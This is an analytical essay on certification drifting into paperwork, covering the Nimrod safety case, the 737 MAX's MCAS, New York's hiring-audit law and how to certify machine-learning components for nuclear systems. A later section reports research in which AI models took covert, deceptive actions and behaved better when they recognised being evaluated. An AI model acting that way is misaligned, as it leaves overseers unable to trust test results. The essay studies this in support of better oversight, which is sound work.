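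The armed services and their regulator would write these documents themselves, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. The documents would be short and easy to understand, and most of the effort would go to the most serious hazards. This could save some money, since consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case exceeded £3 million, compared with about £400,000 for the first.

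Most of these remedies address something that had gone wrong. Officials are more likely to read a short document, and the engineers at Kinloss could have described the leaks. But the regulator would own each Risk Case and might help write it, and would then find it harder to criticize. The independent airworthiness authority that Haddon-Cave also recommended would have to keep its reviewers separate from its writers.

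He also complained that auditors paid more attention to how a safety case was produced than to whether it was right. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". The Nimrod was therefore probably not an isolated case, although neither inquiry measured how common the problem was.

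The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. *MASSC Issue 3*, the authority's manual on safety cases, uses the Nimrod to illustrate the common pitfalls. The manual still uses the term "safety case", so the new name did not last.

It is harder to tell whether the documents are better. In 2016 the RAF grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection revealed serious wiring problems. This could mean that engineers had overlooked aging wires for years, or that the new system had made officials more willing to ground aircraft.

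### How MCAS grew

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

Flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to both crashes. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

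Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual maneuvers at high speed. During flight testing, it extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tail has less effect, and so allowed the software to move the tail much further. This made a false sensor reading more dangerous, especially close to the ground. Boeing did not send the FAA's certification engineers revised documents describing the change.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) is based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff, who collected about 600,000 pages of records. It blames flawed design criteria, production pressure and faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would respond. According to the committee, Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements.

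Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react largely determined how dangerous MCAS looked on paper. A false activation is a nuisance if pilots correct it within a few seconds, but it can destroy the aircraft if they hesitate. Boeing had reason to doubt that they would always be quick, because one of its own pilots had taken about ten seconds to respond in a test scenario, with "catastrophic" results. Airline pilots were also likely to be slower than Boeing expected because nobody had told them about MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that competition with Airbus's A320neo added to the pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule.

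### Delegated certification

The FAA lets manufacturers do part of the certification work on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Boeing employees therefore checked parts of Boeing's own aircraft. The company's engineers know the design better than anyone in government, which is a good argument for this arrangement. But they also work for a company that loses money if they delay the aircraft.

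The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the arrangement in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021). The auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA significantly misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. They attributed this partly to poor communication and partly to FAA guidance that dealt badly with new technology in existing aircraft models.

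World of Aviation reported that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees. An office that small can't check every document from a large manufacturer, so it must choose which to examine. Its choices depend on how the company describes each system, and a system that sounds minor may get little attention. It is therefore important for the company to tell the regulator when a minor system becomes a powerful one.

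"Paperwork" fairly describes the Nimrod safety case but only partly describes the 737 MAX certification. The organizations behind the Nimrod case broke their own rules, and reading the reports as those rules required would probably have exposed the open hazards. Stricter compliance would have helped less with the MAX, because the process itself allowed the FAA to certify the aircraft without fully understanding MCAS.

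House staff argued that two fatal crashes of a "compliant airplane" in under five months proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Two crashes from the same cause are much stronger evidence for this than a single crash would be, since no practical set of rules can prevent every accident. By convention, a single failure condition that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew ten million hours, more than the MAX had flown, would have about a 1 percent chance of even one such crash.

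One party's staff wrote the House report, but the independent inspector general described many of the same problems. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican leadership, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again. Measuring pilots' reactions is much better than assuming them, but the results are weak evidence if the manufacturer can influence the test.

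### Documents in place of judgment

In PRP and both aircraft cases, a signed document came to stand in for a difficult judgment about risk. QinetiQ signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it, much as a PRP commander could certify a candidate without thinking about the file. The Nimrod case alone shows that this can happen when a machine is being certified, even without any deception by the machine. People wrote, checked and approved the documents, and some of them had reasons to leave out bad news.

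The errors mostly went in opposite directions, with PRP keeping too many fit people off duty by 2010 and aviation officials passing unsafe aircraft. Incentives probably explain much of the difference. PRP commanders had more to fear from keeping a doubtful technician on duty than from suspending her. For BAE, Boeing and the British ministry, finding a serious hazard meant redesign, delay and expense, and few outsiders were likely to notice a weak analysis.

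The earlier model of a commander's choice gives the same result. If the loss from a needless stop is 200 instead of 5, as it might be for grounding a fleet, the threshold for intervening without an inspector rises from 0.5 percent to about 17 percent.

A commander who misjudges a technician is wrong about one person, but a design flaw is present in every aircraft built to that design. Wrongly approving a design is therefore far more dangerous, though a single correction can also repair the whole fleet.

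Part of the contrast may come from how the cases came to light. Aircraft investigators start with a crash, so they are bound to find an aircraft that somebody should have stopped. The PRP panels mostly interviewed people who were tired of needless suspensions, but PRP had also kept people it should have removed, such as the submariner Shyam Drizpaul. Aviation officials may also have delayed many safe designs for poor reasons, but such delays don't lead to public inquiries.

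## Whether certification of machine-learning components would drift the same way

A machine-learning component's behavior comes from training on data instead of from written rules. For example, a program might learn to flag possible cracks in X-ray images of missile motors. No engineer wrote down what counts as a crack, so a certifier can't approve the program by reading its rules. She has to judge it from test results and records of how its developers built it, much as a commander in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) judges a technician from files and observation. Some of the pressures that turned PRP into paperwork would probably affect her too. But she could test the program on thousands of images in a day, while a commander couldn't test a technician that way.

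### The rules in late 2026

The US has no known certification regime specifically for machine-learning components in nuclear systems, though a classified one may exist. The public rules are general ones for either nuclear software or autonomous weapons.

The closest existing standard to one for certifying machine-learning components is the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a mandatory manual for organizations that design, develop or modify such software. The Air Force last amended it in August 2022. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* that the service later gathered more than 80 weapons safety experts for three days to rewrite it. A companion Air Force manual covers ordinary equipment used around nuclear weapons. The Air Force Safety Center must approve any modification that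 could affect that equipment's software.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement.

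Congress has addressed nuclear weapons more directly, declaring in the fiscal 2025 defense authorization act that it is US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't give certifiers a test to apply. In 2026 a Senate panel approved further rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's vote did not make them law.

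A February 2025 guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) tells testers to join AI projects early and keep evaluating a system as developers refine it. Three months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. A smaller office can still set good standards, but it will have to rely more on what developers report.

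An instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, covers code written with the help of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that developers must treat such code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Each project also keeps a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used. That record would help an investigator trace a fault in the crack detector, but a detector with a complete record could still miss cracks.

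### Audits that employers post online

New York City has tried to regulate machine-learning software through public records, much as PRP inspectors relied on files. Two investigations show how the city's approach worked.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools tested for bias every year by an independent auditor. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employers must post a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, though American employers generally try to stay above 0.8 because a lower figure can lead to a discrimination complaint.

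For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students looked for these documents on the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers about anything they had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

This doesn't mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether its own use of a tool meets that test, so two companies can use the same software and reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. The researchers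 called this "null compliance".

The posted audits looked almost uniformly good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Selective posting could easily produce such a clean record. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 40 employers with good results post them but only two with bad results do, 95 percent of the posted audits will look fine.

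The evidence for selective posting is indirect, since the auditors were describing their own experience and only 16 people were interviewed. The website search also took place within months of the law's start. More audits appeared later, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) studied 116 of them.

Government enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report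 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The 17 problems may have come from fewer than 17 companies. DLA Piper is a law firm, and Timko and Schmidt's company sells bias audits, so both have an interest in making stricter enforcement sound likely. Still, the difference between one and 17 is large, and both reviews covered the same companies.

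The choice of companies matters even more. The agency chose its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already posted an audit, so it checked only those that had taken a visible step to comply and missed any that wrongly considered themselves exempt. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its method could hardly have found any. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints.

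Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies even more on disclosure. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that it borrows from New York's framework but does not require an audit. Employers must instead give people a notice that lists, among other things, the tool's trade name and data sources. An employer could meet these requirements without finding out whether its tool discriminates, although a court may take any testing into account.

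The New York case is good evidence that records can replace judgment when the subject is software. Unlike PRP units, which produced too many records because inspectors were strict, employers in New York may have produced too few because the agency rarely checked. Nuclear certification would probably be inspected more closely than hiring, so it might drift toward too many records, as PRP did.

The same question of scope could still arise. If the strict rules covered only components that "decide", a program office could describe its crack detector as merely advising an engineer. That description would be formally accurate even if the engineer had stopped looking at images the detector passed.

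### When a test stops measuring

Certifiers could test the component instead of reading documents, but a test can lose its value as developers rely on it. OpenAI found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug report in public software. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

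Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 problems |
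|---|---|
| Tests demand particular details that a correct fix need not have | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the problem never mentioned | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% |

In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description did not give, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Similarly, PRP inspectors recorded a major finding because a sticker was half an inch too small.

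OpenAI examined the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4 percent it found flawed is not an estimate for the whole set. But those flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that wrote excellent code might score only about 84 percent unless its code somehow matched what the hidden tests required.

OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or the original programmers' fixes. The fixes were public, so they had probably been in the training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the answers, and it stopped reporting the scores.

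OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it examined, but its own model showed the same fault, and Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The case has something in common with the cheating at Malmstrom, where officers shared test answers, but nobody at an AI company needs to have meant to cheat, since the answers could enter the training data along with millions of other web pages.

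A nuclear certifier could prevent this kind of leak by keeping her test images secret, but repeated attempts would still be a problem. Suppose the crack detector misses 3 cracks in every 1,000. It has about a 5 percent chance of finding every crack in a test of 1,000. If the developer submits 20 versions that are no better on average, and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64 percent. Its certificate would look the same as one that a much better program earned on its first attempt. To prevent this, the certifier should record every attempt and use new images for the final test.

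### Programs that recognize a test

Some people in the PRP learned to stay away from the doctor to avoid scrutiny that could hurt their careers. Software has no career to protect, but some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

OpenAI and the research company Apollo Research studied this in 2025. They were trying to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a set of written rules against deception, and then ran them through 26 evaluations that differed from the training exercises. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these results:

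| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell considerably, but the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. To check whether this affected their behavior, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning to add or remove such remarks. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when it did not. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the evaluation.

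Another result suggests that the problem could grow without anyone intending it. In a separate training run, OpenAI trained a model only to be more capable, with no safety training. The share of answers that mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0 percent early in the run to 20.6 percent late in the run.

The improvement was also smaller in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 percent in a test built to resemble real use of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It does not fully understand the gap, but says one possible reason is that models recognize when they are being tested.

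Even a modest effect of this kind could make a certificate misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases it classifies as tests and 10 percent of the others. If it classifies 90 percent of the inspector's cases as tests, she will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.9 percent. If it classifies only 10 percent of real cases as tests, the rate in service will be 9.1 percent, nearly five times as high.

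There are good reasons not to apply this to every component. The researchers could count only the awareness that models put into words, and the models often guessed wrongly about what an evaluation was for. The models are also old by now, although Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists later checks of newer models for test awareness. Most importantly, these are general-purpose language models that write out long chains of reasoning, whereas a crack detector that turns an image into a score has no comparable way to recognize that it is being inspected.

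A simple detector could still do better in tests than in service, for example because the test images are cleaner. An inspector can reduce this gap by using images from ordinary shifts. With a language model, she would also have to hide from the model that it is being tested, and nobody can be sure how well that works. This is a strong argument for keeping language models out of nuclear functions where a narrower program would be enough.

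### What it costs to retest every update

PRP required a new check when something about a person changed. Developers may change software every month, and each new version is in some respects a new candidate for certification.

Suppose the certifier wants to be 95 percent confident that the detector misses fewer than 1 crack in 10,000. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She needs enough trials that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 percent chance of a perfect result:

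(1 − 0.0001)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 30,000.

Testing 12 versions a year would take about 360,000 trials. The standard would also reject many good versions. The table assumes that every version is ten times better than required, missing only 1 crack in 100,000.

| | No misses allowed | One miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per version | 30,000 | 47,400 |
| Trials per year | 360,000 | 569,000 |
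| Chance that a good version passes | 74% | 92% |
| Chance that all 12 pass | 3% | 36% |

If the standard allowed no misses, a developer who did excellent work all year would almost certainly fail at least once and then have an understandable reason to ask for an exception.

Whether the number of trials is a problem depends on how long each trial takes. If the program takes one second per image, 360,000 images need 100 hours of computer time. If each trial were a one-hour physical test, the same number would keep 41 test rigs running around the clock for a year.

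The main difficulty in testing the crack detector is finding enough images of cracks. Every trial has to include a crack, since a program that never flagged anything would do very well on images of sound motors. Nobody has 30,000 cracked missile motors to photograph, let alone 360,000. The engineers would have to reuse images or create artificial cracks, and the result would depend on how closely the artificial cracks resemble real ones.

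Under time pressure, the program office would probably first stop using fresh images, because a test on last month's images produces the same certificate, and then skip the full test for updates that someone had classified as minor. If only 2 of the 12 versions counted as major, the office would run 300,000 fewer trials a year. But if each of the other ten had a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one did.

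The Pentagon already uses a threshold like this for weapons that shoot down drones. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a 2026 memorandum that stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. This rule is sensible for hardware that stays the same, but it is harder to apply to a machine-learning component, because retraining on a few hundred new images can change its outputs for images that nobody meant to affect. Engineers can't tell whether a change is material without doing much of the testing that the exemption is supposed to avoid. A system can also become more dangerous while the regulator's documents still describe an earlier version, as happened when Boeing expanded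 the 737 MAX's flight software.

### What inspectors could do with software

Despite these problems, software is easier to test than people. An inspector can copy the exact version in use and test it without taking it out of service. She can give two versions the same images, or show one version the same crack under a hundred different lighting conditions. A technician tested this way would get tired and remember the earlier questions. PRP inspectors relied on files partly because they had no practical way to test a commander's judgment on a large number of cases.

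Comparing versions could also make updates much less work to check. The inspector can run the new detector and the last fully tested one on thousands of images from the field without knowing the correct answer for each. If the two disagree on only 20 of 30,000 images, engineers can examine those 20 to see whether the new version is worse. This can't replace the original test, because mistakes that both versions make will go unnoticed.

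Each new version has to be compared with the last fully tested version. If each monthly update changed the program's answers on 1 image in 10,000, every update would look trivial. After 12 updates, the program could answer as many as 12 images in 10,000 differently from the version the inspector tested.

A certifier who rejects a detector can still test it by running it on live images for a year, with its answers hidden from the maintenance crew, and then checking whether the rejection was right. She could then measure needless rejections, something the Pentagon never measured for PRP.

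Bulk testing is least useful for the most dangerous functions. If a component had to meet the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, about one in a billion, the same formula would require 3 billion trials without a failure. A fast computer could run them, but nobody could show that the 3 billion invented situations resembled the rare one that would matter. Certifiers would have to rely on limits that work even if the component fails, such as a separate switch that the component cannot operate.

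So certification could concentrate on behavior if inspectors had good test cases and the authority to use them, though it is less certain that they would do so. The New York agency could have consulted the city's technology office about its reviews, and it had a formal workbook for investigations, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when deciding about potential violations.

### Pressure to approve and pressure to reject

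A certifier of nuclear components could face pressure to reject too much, as PRP commanders did, or to approve too much, as aviation officials did.

The danger of a nuclear accident would push her toward caution, but in 2026 political pressure in defense generally favored speed. The President's June memorandum set a 90-day deadline for new rules on autonomy. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn about a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego 2026). The letter expresses his fear but is not evidence that the Pentagon had shortened any testing.

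The counter-drone memorandum goes further in that direction. It requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to send a joint task force written reasons for any denial. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the aim as reforming historically slow approval processes.

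The memorandum does not cover nuclear weapons, and the argument for speed is stronger when troops may face drones tomorrow. But it is a working example of a penalty for needless rejection, which PRP lacked. Like the 1993 PRP directive, it seems to require more explanation for a refusal than for an approval, since the Pentagon's summary mentions written reasons only for denials. An official with doubts and little time would therefore find it easier to approve.

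### Safeguards that follow from the PRP record

PRP has not properly tested any of the following safeguards, so its history can suggest them but can't show that they work.

**Sampled retests** have the best support. GAO found the unexplained certifications of 1992 by opening folders at random, and the Navy still samples health records. For software, an inspector could choose versions at random, without warning, and give them the full test on fresh images. Testing two of a year's 12 versions would take about 60,000 trials instead of 360,000. If only one version were faulty, the inspector would have a 17 percent chance of picking it, so she should also compare every version with the last one that passed the full test. The random tests would mainly discourage developers from tuning each version to a familiar set of images.

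**Penalties for needless rejection** are harder to get right. In the earlier model of a commander's choice, penalizing both errors equally removed the inspector's influence on his threshold. That would help with a certifier who rejects everything to protect herself, but it would do harm in an organization already rushing to approve, as Boeing was. It would be safer to start by requiring a few sentences of explanation for every close decision, whichever way it goes, and running some rejected versions in the background. Once the organization knows which error is more common, it can decide which one to penalize.

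**Expiry of local additions** would help remove the kind of extra check that PRP commanders were afraid to drop. If each extra test lapsed after two years unless someone renewed it, nobody would have to decide to drop it. Renewing only tests that had caught something would be too strict, however. If 1 version in 100 has a certain fault, a test that always detects it still has about a 79 percent chance of finding nothing in 24 monthly versions. Engineers can check the test sooner by deliberately putting the fault into a copy of the program and seeing whether the test detects it.

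The New York law also suggests that somebody other than the program office should decide whether a component falls under the strict rules and whether an update is minor. PRP had less need of this safeguard because its rules defined which positions needed certification, and it was fairly easy to see whether a person handled a weapon. It is much harder to see how far an engineer relies on a component's advice. An inspector could test this by adding a few images of cracked motors that the component has wrongly marked as sound to the engineer's normal work, without telling the engineer, and counting how many the engineer catches.
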